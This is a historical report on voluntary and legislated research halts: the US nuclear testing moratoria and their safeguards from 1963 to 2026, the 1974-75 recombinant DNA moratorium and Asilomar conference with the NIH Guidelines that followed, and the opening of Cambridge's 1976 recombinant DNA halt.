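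Senators wanted the president himself to commit to the safeguards. Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader, and Everett Dirksen, the Republican minority leader, went to see Kennedy, who sent them a letter on 10 September with "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" that included the four safeguards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009), the letter was instrumental in winning over Dirksen, and with him the Senate. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September. It would have failed if 15 of its supporters had voted against it. Opposition from both Dirksen and the Joint Chiefs could plausibly have moved that many, though nobody can tell from the roll call.

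### Testing moves underground

The government kept its promise to test. The American figures below come from the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) and exclude joint tests with Britain. The Soviet figures come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. The American count for 1958 is higher than the number announced that year because officials later disclosed more tests.

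| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 18 | 6 |
| 1956 | 18 | 9 |
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |
| 1963 | 43 | 0 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 |
| 1965 | 38 | 14 |
| 1966 | 48 | 18 |
| 1967 | 42 | 17 |
| 1968 | 56 | 17 |
| 1969 | 46 | 19 |
| 1970 | 39 | 16 |

After 1963, both countries tested less than in 1962, an exceptionally busy year, but more than in the years before the first moratorium. The United States averaged about 23 tests a year from 1955 to 1957 and about 45 a year from 1964 to 1970. The Soviet average rose from about 10 to about 16.

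In 1963 nobody was sure how much scientists could learn from underground nuclear explosions, but they learned a great deal. Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, said in 1971 that the tests since 1963 had made the Poseidon and Minuteman III missile systems possible in their existing form. Without the tests, he thought, the missiles might have been a fraction as effective against defended targets. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, calls the 1963 test ban treaty a public health success because it ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers, but adds that it helped them develop weapons by making underground tests routine.

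The Joint Chiefs kept checking whether the government was honouring the bargain. In 1977 they sent the secretary of defence their fifteenth status report. According to a Department of Defense chronology, they judged readiness to test in the atmosphere adequate, but support for underground testing and the laboratories only "marginally adequate".

By then the government had begun to loosen the readiness promise. Keeping crews and equipment ready for atmospheric tests was expensive, and underground tests had made them less useful. In January 1976 President Ford reduced Safeguard C to a "basic capability" to resume, with no mention of doing so promptly. In 1993 Congress prohibited spending on even that capability. The United States did not return to atmospheric testing after either change.

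American testing eventually declined, to 24 tests in 1971, 14 in 1980 and 6 in 1992, although no treaty limited the number. The two superpowers signed treaties in 1974 and 1976 that limited each underground explosion to 150 kilotons. The Senate approved both by 98 to 0 in September 1990, after negotiators had strengthened the verification rules. It attached an updated set of safeguards, one of which still called for "effective and continuing" underground tests, but Congress suspended testing two years later.

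### The law that stopped American tests

The Soviet Union stopped testing first. Mikhail Gorbachev became its leader in 1985, declared a moratorium that August and extended it through 1986. The Reagan administration refused to join, and von Hippel writes that pressure from the Soviet military forced Gorbachev to let testing resume. The Soviet Union carried out 23 tests in 1987. In February 1989 an underground test in Kazakhstan leaked radioactive gas, and the protests that followed shut down the main Soviet test site. The last Soviet test took place in the Arctic on 24 October 1990. A year later Gorbachev announced a new moratorium, and Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, continued it.

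American campaigners had spent those years pressing for a matching halt. *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban* (Cortright, 2025) describes a petition that gathered more than a million signatures in three months and civil disobedience by thousands of people at the Nevada test site. In 1986 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to stop paying for tests above one kiloton. It passed similar measures in the next two years, but the Senate blocked them all.

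The Senate changed its position in 1992 and voted 68 to 26 for an amendment to halt nuclear testing. Mark Hatfield, a Republican who had seen Hiroshima a month after the bombing, sponsored it with James Exon, a hawkish Democrat, and George Mitchell, the majority leader. President George H. W. Bush opposed a halt, but the sponsors had attached the amendment to a spending bill that contained money for Texas, his home state, and he signed the bill on 2 October.

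The law controlled testing through the budget. As the text that Hatfield introduced in the Congressional Record of 3 August 1992 puts it, money from any federal act could pay for a nuclear test only if the section permitted that test. The final version had three stages:

- For nine months, the United States could not test at all.
- From then until 30 September 1996, it could carry out up to 15 tests to deal with specific safety and reliability problems. Up to three could be joint tests with Britain, which had no test site of its own.
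- After 30 September 1996, it could not test unless another country did.

The exception in the last stage would lift the prohibition altogether if another country tested after the 1996 date. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US statutes, has this old wording in a note. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, so on a literal reading the law stopped forbidding American tests that month, and presidents continued the halt as a matter of policy. Congress replaced the wording in 2013.

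### Money in place of tests

The nine months ran out in the summer of 1993, under President Clinton. The laboratories wanted all 15 permitted tests: six for Los Alamos, six for Livermore and three for Britain. The request needed approval from Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary. She had no background in nuclear weapons, and she surprised her staff by asking to hear the arguments first. She invited the laboratory directors and several outsiders, including von Hippel.

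The tests were hard to justify under the law. A safety test had to involve adding a particular safety feature to an existing warhead. The laboratories could offer an explosive less likely to go off in an accident, but the Navy had refused to put it in its missile warheads. For a reliability test, the president had to certify that it was vital to national security, but the laboratories did not seem to have specific doubts about any weapon.

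O'Leary was plainly unconvinced. As von Hippel remembers it, Al Narath, who directed the Sandia laboratory, then told her in effect that the laboratories could accept not testing if they received as much money as they had for testing. This is one participant's recollection 26 years later, and von Hippel opposed the tests, but what followed is consistent with his account. Clinton overruled his defence secretary, his secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and extended the moratorium on 3 July 1993. That autumn a White House official was enforcing a minimum of 3.6 billion dollars a year for the weapons programme and telling budget staff to let the laboratories decide how to spend it.

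In his July announcement, Clinton had warned that if another country tested, he would order preparations for American tests and seek approval from Congress. China tested on 5 October. The United States did not test in response, and in March 1994 Clinton extended the halt again, to September 1995. China kept testing until July 1996, and France carried out a final series in 1995 and 1996.

The money paid for what is now the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which is meant to keep old warheads dependable without exploding them. Scientists test the parts separately and study how they age. At Los Alamos, a large X-ray machine photographs mock warhead cores as conventional explosives crush them. Other experiments compress real plutonium but stay subcritical, so the chain reaction dies out. Livermore built the National Ignition Facility for 3.5 billion dollars, with 192 laser beams that squeeze tiny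 pellets of hydrogen fuel. Computer models simulate the whole explosion, and scientists check them against these experiments and the records of past tests. When parts wear out, the laboratories and factories replace them and try to stay close to the tested design.

Reproducing a warhead's original materials can be difficult. When engineers refurbished the W76, the most numerous American warhead, they had to relearn how to make one of its materials, codenamed Fogbank. Barry Hannah, who chaired the project's oversight group, said that small differences in the nuclear part of a warhead could have major effects on its performance.

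Every year the secretaries of energy and defence tell the president whether the weapons are safe and reliable. They had done so 13 times by 2009 and had never found a test necessary. Congress appropriated $68.9 billion for the programme for budget years 1996 to 2008, an average of about $5.3 billion a year and slightly more than presidents had requested.

Critics still thought the government was neglecting the safeguards. Robert Gates, then secretary of defence, spoke of a "serious brain drain" of veteran designers, and the director of Los Alamos said that rising costs and tight budgets endangered the basis of stewardship. The Congressional Research Service attributes the disagreement to the wording of the safeguards, which did not specify how the government should carry them out, so nobody could measure whether it had.

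### Zero yield and the Senate's refusal

Negotiations on a complete ban began in Geneva in 1994. They raised the question of how small an explosion has to be before it stops counting as a test, which the declarations of 1958 had left open. On 11 August 1995 Clinton said that the United States would seek a ban at zero yield. This would outlaw any nuclear explosion, however small, because it involves a chain reaction that grows without control. The ban would therefore cover the tiny experiments that American scientists prepared for 1960, but it would still allow subcritical experiments.

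A zero-yield limit leaves no threshold to argue over, but distant instruments cannot verify compliance for the smallest tests, which may release only as much energy as a few kilograms of TNT.

Clinton made his support for the treaty conditional on six safeguards. Stewardship replaced underground testing, while the promises about laboratories, readiness to test, monitoring and intelligence stayed. Under the sixth safeguard, the United States would withdraw from the treaty and resume testing if the secretaries could no longer certify an important type of warhead and the president decided that tests were necessary.

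The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and the United States signed that day. It cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it. As of October 2025, eight of them had not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and the United States. A ninth, Russia, ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, with 48 votes for and 51 against, after agreeing without dissent to make the safeguards binding on future presidents. Jesse Helms, a leading opponent of the treaty, said his side had no problems with the safeguards. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty with the safeguards, as their predecessors had in 1963.

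A package of safeguards much like that of 1963 failed to win the 1999 treaty even a simple majority in the Senate. One likely reason is that the treaty would have ended the underground tests that made the 1963 ban acceptable to the military. Opponents doubted that stewardship could replace testing, that inspectors could catch cheats, and that a ban would stop other countries from getting the bomb. Party politics mattered too. Republicans controlled the Senate, and von Hippel says that Senator Jon Kyl had secretly collected commitments to vote no before the debate, which the Republican leadership kept short.

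### Did the guarantees make the halt last?

Defenders of the safeguards can point out that presidents of both parties kept the moratorium after 1999, even though the treaty had failed, India and Pakistan had tested, and North Korea went on to test six times between 2006 and 2017. Each year the president received a formal judgement that the weapons worked, from officials whose laboratories were doing well without tests. By 2008 most of the weapons establishment had concluded that it could rely on the existing designs indefinitely. Gorbachev, by contrast, stopped testing without winning over his military, and his first moratorium ended within two years, though the American refusal to join also weakened his position.

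Stewardship cannot explain how the halt began, because Congress stopped the tests in October 1992 and O'Leary's review and the budget floor came the following year. The end of the Cold War is a better explanation. The Soviet Union had stopped testing and then dissolved, and the United States was down to six or seven tests a year. Cortright gives more credit to the campaigners, and the House votes of 1986 to 1988 show that many politicians wanted a halt while the Cold War was still on. Neither explanation accounts as well for why the halt continued over the following three decades, when relations with Russia deteriorated badly and most of the campaigners stopped campaigning.

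A third explanation is that the United States had the most to gain from a world without tests. By the Arms Control Association's count, it has carried out 1,030 of the 2,056 known tests, against 715 for the Soviet Union and 45 for China. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025) for Defense News agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up. Any American president would therefore have a reason not to test, with or without promises to the laboratories. But old test data are worth much more to a country with the scientists and computers to use them, and stewardship pays for both. The American advantage in data also does little to explain why China stopped in 1996, with far less data than its rivals.

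Some critics of the safeguards accept that they worked but object to what they achieved. The evidence supports them for 1963, when the guarantee consisted largely of more tests and better weapons. For the period after 1992 it is mixed, because the guarantees of the 1990s preserved the laboratories and their budgets but not testing. Von Hippel found that spending on the weapons programme had risen well above Cold War levels by 2019, even though the number of operational American warheads had fallen by about 80 percent. He attributes only part of the increase to stewardship, and the United States had introduced no new warhead designs in that time.

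The safeguards probably did more to sustain the halt in testing than to bring it about. They gave the people best placed to demand new tests a reason not to. No one can say how long the moratorium would have lasted without them, since no country with a similarly large arsenal stopped testing at the same time, under otherwise equal conditions, and let its laboratories decline. The particular promises mattered less than the people who made them expected. The government gave up underground testing and then, in 1993, readiness for atmospheric tests, and the restraint continued after both changes.

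### The dispute over resuming tests

At the end of October 2025, President Trump said he had told the military to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Days later he said in a television interview that other countries were testing and the United States would too. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, whose department runs the weapons laboratories, said nuclear explosions were not planned "at this time". President Putin said Russia would test if the United States did. Cortright thinks preparing the Nevada site could take 18 months or more.

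The meaning of "equal basis" depends on what other countries are doing. No country has announced a nuclear test since North Korea's in September 2017, but American officials have accused Russia and China of secretly carrying out very small nuclear explosions. In 2019 the head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had tried to hide it by muffling the blast in a cavity, a technique called decoupling. Russia and China deny breaking their moratoria.

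The test ban treaty's monitoring network has been running for years, although the treaty is not in force. Cortright counts 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The organisation that runs the network reported that two very small seismic events occurred 12 seconds apart on the day DiNanno named. Both were far below about 500 tons of TNT, the level at which the network can reliably identify a nuclear explosion, and the organisation said it could not determine their cause from these data alone. Such signals might come from a muffled explosion of a few hundred tons, an ordinary tremor or a mine blast, so the public evidence neither confirms nor refutes the accusation.

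Other officials suggested in 2026 that the president meant small tests. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said in February that an equal basis did not mean a return to huge explosions in the atmosphere, and he pointed to Russia and China as the standard. If he meant very small underground explosions, they would still break the zero-yield rule that the United States has followed since the 1990s.

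On 30 September 2026 the United States set off a large underground explosion in Nevada, using chemical rather than nuclear explosives. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons programme within the Energy Department, said the experiment would improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects it with the kind of testing that American officials accuse China of hiding. Matthew Napoli, a senior NNSA official, said engineers had prepared a very large cavity about 300 metres down to imitate a muffled test, according to *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* (Türkiye Gazetesi, 2026). Washington had still not said clearly whether it would resume nuclear explosions, according to the same report. As of early October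 2026, the United States had announced no nuclear explosions since 23 September 1992.

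## The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974–75 and the Asilomar conference

In July 1974, eleven molecular biologists asked scientists around the world to put off two kinds of experiments with recombinant DNA. No government had ordered the halt, and nobody inspected laboratories to enforce it. Seven months later, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced most of the moratorium with a system of laboratory precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, issued stricter rules in 1976 and began to relax them at the end of 1978.

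### The experiments that raised the alarm

In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, began looking for a way to copy the genes of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals. She planned to join the viral DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA, and put the result into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. In 1971 she described the plan to a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that the viral genes could make *E. coli* dangerous and that the altered bacteria could then infect people.

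According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg agreed to hold off because he could not say with certainty that he and his staff were safe. He also knew that many biochemists new to virus research handled viruses like chemical reagents, without the precautions that microbiologists took. Still, the danger was a guess, and there was some evidence against it. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, found no sign that SV40 had harmed the millions of people who received it in contaminated polio vaccines in the 1950s.

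In January 1973 Berg organised a first, less famous conference at Asilomar on the hazards of research with viruses. According to Yi, Francis Black of Yale warned there that safety measures would reduce the number of research grants and delay progress against cancer, and argued that scientists should accept some risk.

The technique soon became much easier. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid to move a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. With John Morrow, another of Berg's students, they then inserted frog DNA, which the bacteria copied. Boyer described the method in June 1973 at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, and most of those attending voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll (1973), who chaired the meeting, wrote to the academy that scientists might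 eventually create new kinds of viruses with unpredictable effects. They suggested a committee to study the problem but did not ask anyone to stop the experiments.

### What the Berg letter asked scientists to defer

The academy turned to Berg for advice, and he met with a small group of scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* on 26 July. The signers promised to defer two types of experiments and asked scientists everywhere to join them:

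- Making new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to produce toxins, that the strain did not already have. This included plasmids that combined resistance to several clinically useful antibiotics, unless such plasmids already existed in nature.
- Joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids, to other viral DNA or to anything else that replicates by itself.

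The signers only urged caution about putting animal DNA into bacteria. They wanted scientists not to undertake such experiments "lightly", because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses. Under this wording, Morrow could have repeated his frog experiment, and scientists could keep joining DNA from harmless bacteria.

The halt was to last until the hazards had been better evaluated or there were adequate ways to keep the molecules from spreading. The signers did not specify how much evaluation would be enough or who would decide. But they called for an international meeting early in 1975, which gave the halt an approximate end date. They also asked the director of the NIH to consider setting up a committee to oversee research on the hazards and write guidelines.

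The signers admitted that they were acting on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to postpone or abandon worthwhile experiments. Some of those experiments were the signers' own. The letter cites research by Boyer, Cohen, Ronald Davis and David Hogness, who all signed it, as evidence that the technique worked.

### Why the request held

The National Library of Medicine states that scientists universally observed the moratorium, although many protested against it. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also found that everyone complied. Since there were no inspectors, these statements can only mean that no breach became known. But a secret experiment would have done little for a scientist's career unless the results were published, and publishing them would have exposed the breach.

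The field was small and the method only a few years old, though the letter mentions "several groups" that were planning to use it more widely. Few laboratories had the necessary enzymes, plasmids and experience, and their leaders knew one another. The signers included some of the best-known people in molecular biology, so anyone who broke the moratorium would have had to answer to colleagues whose opinion mattered.

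The halt also restricted most scientists very little. It covered only two types of experiments, and a meeting to reconsider it was seven months away. Scientists could keep to a seven-month halt more easily than an indefinite one, especially because their rivals had made the same promise.

Journals and funders helped the moratorium hold, though neither seems to have had to punish anyone. *Science*, *Nature* and the academy's journal all printed the letter, so scientists could not plausibly claim to be unaware of it. The NIH set up its advisory committee in October 1974. Scientists who depended on NIH grants had reason not to offend the agency, even though it did not yet have formal rules to enforce.

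Commercial pressure was weak but growing. The technique still had no practical application in early 1975, but Stanford had filed for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the halt, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The patent application did not conflict with the moratorium, because it covered methods that Cohen and Boyer had already used. If a company had been waiting to sell the product of a deferred experiment, a voluntary moratorium would have been much harder to maintain.

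No one can say how much each of these conditions mattered, since they were all present at once. There is some evidence that goodwill alone would not have lasted. By spring 1976, more than a year after Asilomar, scientists were still working under voluntary agreements while the NIH wrote its rules. NIH director Donald Fredrickson later recalled that these agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists" (Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*).

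### The conference of February 1975

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in Pacific Grove. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants: 83 from American research, government and industrial institutions, 51 from similar institutions abroad, and 21 journalists. The organisers invited the people the session chairmen had picked, scientists who were using recombinant DNA or thinking of doing so, and experts on the hazards. They did not ask government agencies to send official representatives.

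Groups of four to six specialists had drafted proposals on plasmids, animal viruses and DNA from higher organisms. At the end of the third day, the organisers combined the results into a provisional statement. Participants debated it section by section in the final session and voted on the amended proposals by a show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the research should go ahead with precautions.

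Participants disagreed more about how large the risks were and how strict the precautions should be. Nobody had data that could settle the matter, and many lacked training in infectious disease. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but no longer believed in the danger. Grace reports that he, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against the organisers' document at the end.

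A few lawyers also attended, including Daniel Singer, Maxine Singer's husband. They warned the scientists that if a recombinant organism hurt someone, the victim could sue the researchers and their universities. This gave even the sceptics a selfish reason to want agreed precautions, because a scientist who had followed them would presumably be easier to defend in court. Grace lists liability risk among the factors that seemed to matter.

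### Matching containment to risk

Under the final statement, an experiment's containment level depended on its estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, divide experiments into four levels:

- For minimal risk, researchers wear laboratory coats, disinfect contaminated materials promptly, and do not eat, drink or smoke in the laboratory.
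- For low risk, they also restrict access and use safety cabinets for work that could spray droplets into the air.
- For moderate risk, they wear gloves for infectious material and keep the laboratory at lower air pressure than its surroundings, so that air leaks in rather than out.
- For high risk, they work behind air locks, change clothes, shower on leaving, and treat the air and waste before releasing them.

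In addition to physical barriers, the participants wanted biological containment, which meant using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Bacteria that a researcher spilled or swallowed would die before they could spread. Participants spent some of their free time at Asilomar planning how to build these strains, which the organisers thought could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude.

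The two kinds of containment made a bargain possible. Cautious scientists got precautions for every experiment, and impatient ones could restart most of the work. The 1974 letter had asked scientists to defer any experiment that joined DNA from animal viruses to a plasmid. Under the new statement, they could go ahead with the precautions set for moderate-risk work, usually using weakened bacteria. The letter had only urged caution about inserting DNA from mammals, but the statement required similar precautions for that work too.

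The participants kept a smaller group of experiments on hold. Scientists were not to copy DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or DNA that contained toxin genes. They were also not to grow more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make products harmful to people, animals or plants. The statement set no end date for these restrictions, which were to last as long as containment was too weak for the work.

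The organisers conceded that the levels were largely guesses. They expected to start with strict standards and adjust them as knowledge improved. But the precautions limited the experiments scientists needed to measure the risk. Fredrickson later wrote in a memoir of the period that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks" (Fredrickson).

### The NIH Guidelines of 1976

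The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time the day after the conference. It adopted the Asilomar recommendations as temporary rules and spent the rest of 1975 writing permanent ones. Most of the scientists who wrote in about an early draft considered it too lax. In December the committee compared three versions and voted on them item by item. When its chairman telephoned Fredrickson to say that the country had rules, Fredrickson told him that he wanted a public hearing first, which he held in February 1976.

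The NIH Guidelines took effect on 23 June 1976. In its announcement, NIH (1976) described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. P1 is standard laboratory practice, and P4 requires the kind of isolated facility used for the most dangerous known germs. They also set three levels of biological containment for a laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12:

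- EK1 is the ordinary K-12 strain, which seldom establishes itself in the human gut.
- EK2 is a version weakened so that about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.
- EK3 is an EK2 strain whose safety researchers have also confirmed in animals.

Each experiment needed one level of each kind. The table gives some of the combinations Singer lists. The figures for animals and plants are for "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher inserts a mixture of fragments from an organism's whole DNA and so may transfer an unknown harmful gene.

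| Source of the DNA put into *E. coli* K-12 | Containment required |
|---|---|
| Primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Animal viruses | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that exchange genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 with EK1 |

Researchers could drop one containment level if they first purified the DNA to 99 percent and showed that it contained no harmful genes. DNA from embryos of primates or cold-blooded vertebrates needed less containment than DNA from adults, because it was less likely to contain viruses.

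Six classes of experiments remained prohibited. Scientists could not use DNA from the more dangerous pathogens and tumour viruses, or deliberately insert genes for potent toxins such as botulinum. They could not make plant diseases more virulent or able to attack more species, or release recombinant organisms into the environment. Nor could they transfer drug resistance to microbes that did not acquire it naturally if this could make a useful drug ineffective. The 10-litre limit on harmful products also remained in force, although the committee could grant exceptions to it.

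Scientists could not always begin an experiment that was permitted. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 strain for approval, so shotgun experiments with adult primate DNA had to be done in one of the few P4 laboratories. The NIH had also certified only a handful of EK2 systems.

The Guidelines were mandatory for laboratories with NIH funding, and other federal agencies soon applied them to their own grantees. Most companies followed them voluntarily. Some communities wanted stricter limits, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a temporary halt. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills in 1977 and 1978 to regulate the research. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, notes that the proposals included a total moratorium until the government had assessed the risks. Scientists lobbied hard against legislation, and none of the bills reached a floor vote.

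### Evidence and the loosening of the rules

Fredrickson thought the Guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. He said the molecular biologists who wrote them had consulted too few experts on infection, and those experts thought K-12 was unlikely to turn into an epidemic germ. In June 1977, a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, brought together the old and new evidence on bacteria and plasmids.

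But the Guidelines contained no procedure for changing them, so they stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years. The NIH had to produce an environmental impact statement, hold more hearings and defend itself in court. One group of environmentalists sued to stop all recombinant DNA research. In another lawsuit, a court refused in March 1978 to block an experiment designed to measure the research's risks.

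The revised Guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979 by Fredrickson's account, though Johnson gives the date of their publication, 22 December 1978. They exempted many experiments, lowered the containment for others and set out a procedure for further changes. The NIH then relaxed the rules several more times:

- In January 1980 it lowered the physical containment for some experiments with K-12, which scientists used in about 80 percent of all studies. Many researchers now had to notify only a committee at their own institution.
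- In November 1980 it lowered containment requirements again.
- In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts.
- In April 1982 it issued a shorter system of controls. Institutions with NIH funding still had to obey it, and certain experiments needed review beforehand.

David Baltimore had signed the 1974 letter and helped organise Asilomar, but in 1981 he and Allan Campbell proposed turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. The committee preferred to keep them mandatory and voted 17 to 3 for the plan that the NIH adopted in 1982.

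Several kinds of evidence supported the relaxation. K-12 survived poorly in the human gut, and scientists learned that bacteria and other organisms exchange DNA in nature more often than they had assumed. Years of experiments had also passed without the feared harm. That safety record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experiments took place under containment and so do not prove that containment was unnecessary. K-12's poor survival is better evidence, since it would have limited the damage even if the precautions had failed. It is less relevant to other bacteria or to deliberately chosen dangerous genes.

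### How long the halt lasted

The length of the moratorium depends on which event counts as its end. The table measures from the letter's publication in *Science* on 26 July 1974.

| Possible end | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar conference closes | 27 February 1975 | 7 months |
| Asilomar statement appears in *Science* | 6 June 1975 | 10 months |
| NIH issues its Guidelines | 23 June 1976 | 23 months |
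| Relaxed Guidelines take effect | 2 January 1979 | 4 years and 5 months |

Seven months is the best figure for the halt the letter requested, because the conference then replaced the halt with conditions for doing the work. Counting until most scientists could read those conditions gives ten months. Some commentators in 1976 treated the NIH Guidelines as the end of the moratorium, which makes sense for scientists who had waited for official rules.

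Some experiments were delayed longer. Much of the work with animal viruses needed weakened bacteria that did not exist when Asilomar ended. The rules still prohibited some experiments outright in April 1981, almost seven years after the letter. January 1979 is therefore a poor end date for the moratorium as a whole, since most research had restarted long before then and some remained forbidden.

The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee together set the field back by two or three years at most. Walters served three terms on that committee and admired its work, so he is not a neutral judge. His estimate covers both the rules and the moratorium, and the moratorium must account for only a small part of the delay.

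### The narrow agenda and its defenders

Critics of Asilomar have objected mainly to the questions it left out. Grace reports that the organisers explicitly excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of people. The programme included a session on ethics and law, but the final statement is almost entirely about laboratory safety. Yi summarises the arguments of historians and other scholars who consider this approach too technocratic. They argue that by treating recombinant DNA as a containment problem, the scientists made themselves the natural experts and shut out other people whom the technology might affect.

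Scientists had been discussing the wider questions for years, so the omission was not an oversight. When Jonathan Beckwith and James Shapiro isolated a bacterial gene at Harvard in 1969, they warned the public about human genetic manipulation. Mertz had taken a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose teacher worried that poor people would bear the risks of gene manipulation. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes an evening in Sicily in 1971 when Berg and about 80 others debated the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering until midnight. Even the smaller Asilomar meeting of 1973 had touched on the social consequences of genetic engineering.

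The critics' best example is commerce. Berg knew about Stanford's patent application before the 1975 conference. Stanford claimed that a patent would help it control the technology and keep it safe, but Yi finds little evidence that it did. Yi also notes that scientists broke the new safety rules during the race to clone insulin. One participant later complained that Asilomar had done little or nothing about the influence of big business on universities and society.

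The exclusion of weapons is easier to defend. In 1972, many countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, had agreed to a convention that prohibits the development of biological weapons. The NIH committee gave this reason in June 1982 when it declined to add its own prohibition on using recombinant DNA for weapons. But the convention had no means of verification, so it could not reassure everyone, and the scientists who knew most about the new methods were well placed to explain how they might be misused.

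A more general complaint about self-regulation is that the people who set the rules wanted to do the experiments, and the agency that enforced them also paid for the research. The early rules were still stricter than later evidence seemed to justify, although such an arrangement might be expected to produce lenient ones. One reason is the scientists' narrow expertise, since specialists in infection were less alarmed than molecular biologists. Fear of legislation probably also encouraged them to be strict. The arrangement may have been less reliable once the alarm faded and the same scientists began to press for fewer rules.

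The organisers defended the restricted guest list at the time, saying it would allow an effective discussion and a frank analysis of the risks. Berg later argued that the field's success may owe much to its early caution. The National Library of Medicine adds that common standards helped the research proceed safely and calmed the public. Walters concedes that the invitation list was narrow and the meeting partly private, but replies that nobody in 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the danger and that scientists earned trust by raising the alarm before anyone was hurt.

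The defenders' case for limiting the agenda to safety is persuasive. In four days, the scientists agreed on air locks and weakened bacteria, but they almost certainly could not have agreed on who should own the technology or whether anyone should alter human genes. If they had tied the moratorium to those questions, it might have had no achievable end. The defenders are less persuasive on public participation, because the organisers could have kept the agenda narrow and still invited people who had no stake in the research. The NIH committee added 14 members, including six who were not biologists, in December 1978, four years after Stanford applied for its patent and two years after Genentech went into business.

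## Cambridge, Massachusetts, halts recombinant DNA work in 1976

In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), decided that people who lived near a laboratory should have a say in its research, a question the scientists at Asilomar had not raised. The council asked both universities to hold off on the riskier recombinant DNA experiments for three months, later added three more, and had a board of residents study the danger. The board recommended that the research go ahead under somewhat stricter rules than those of the NIH, and the council made the board's rules law in February 1977.

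### Harvard's plan reaches the mayor

Harvard wanted to turn part of its Biological Laboratories into a P3 laboratory, the second-highest of the four NIH levels of physical containment. It had to hold a public meeting to get a building permit. The announcement appeared among the classified advertisements in a local newspaper on 19 February 1976 and mentioned research on animal cells, tumours, viruses and plasmids, but not recombinant DNA (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). Few people attended the meeting.

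Harvard's own biologists were the first to object. Carroll Williams said he would move his offices if the university built the laboratory, and Ruth Hubbard asked whether visitors might become infected. Some critics were close to Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that grew out of the antiwar movement. On 8 June the weekly *Boston Phoenix* ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard", and a secretary showed it to Mayor Alfred Vellucci.

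Vellucci had picked fights with Harvard for years and once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. His voters lived mainly in industrial East Cambridge, and he suspected that years of work in the city had given his father a fatal disease. The city manager had seen no reason to get involved because nobody had raised a health issue, but Vellucci called a public hearing.

### The hearings

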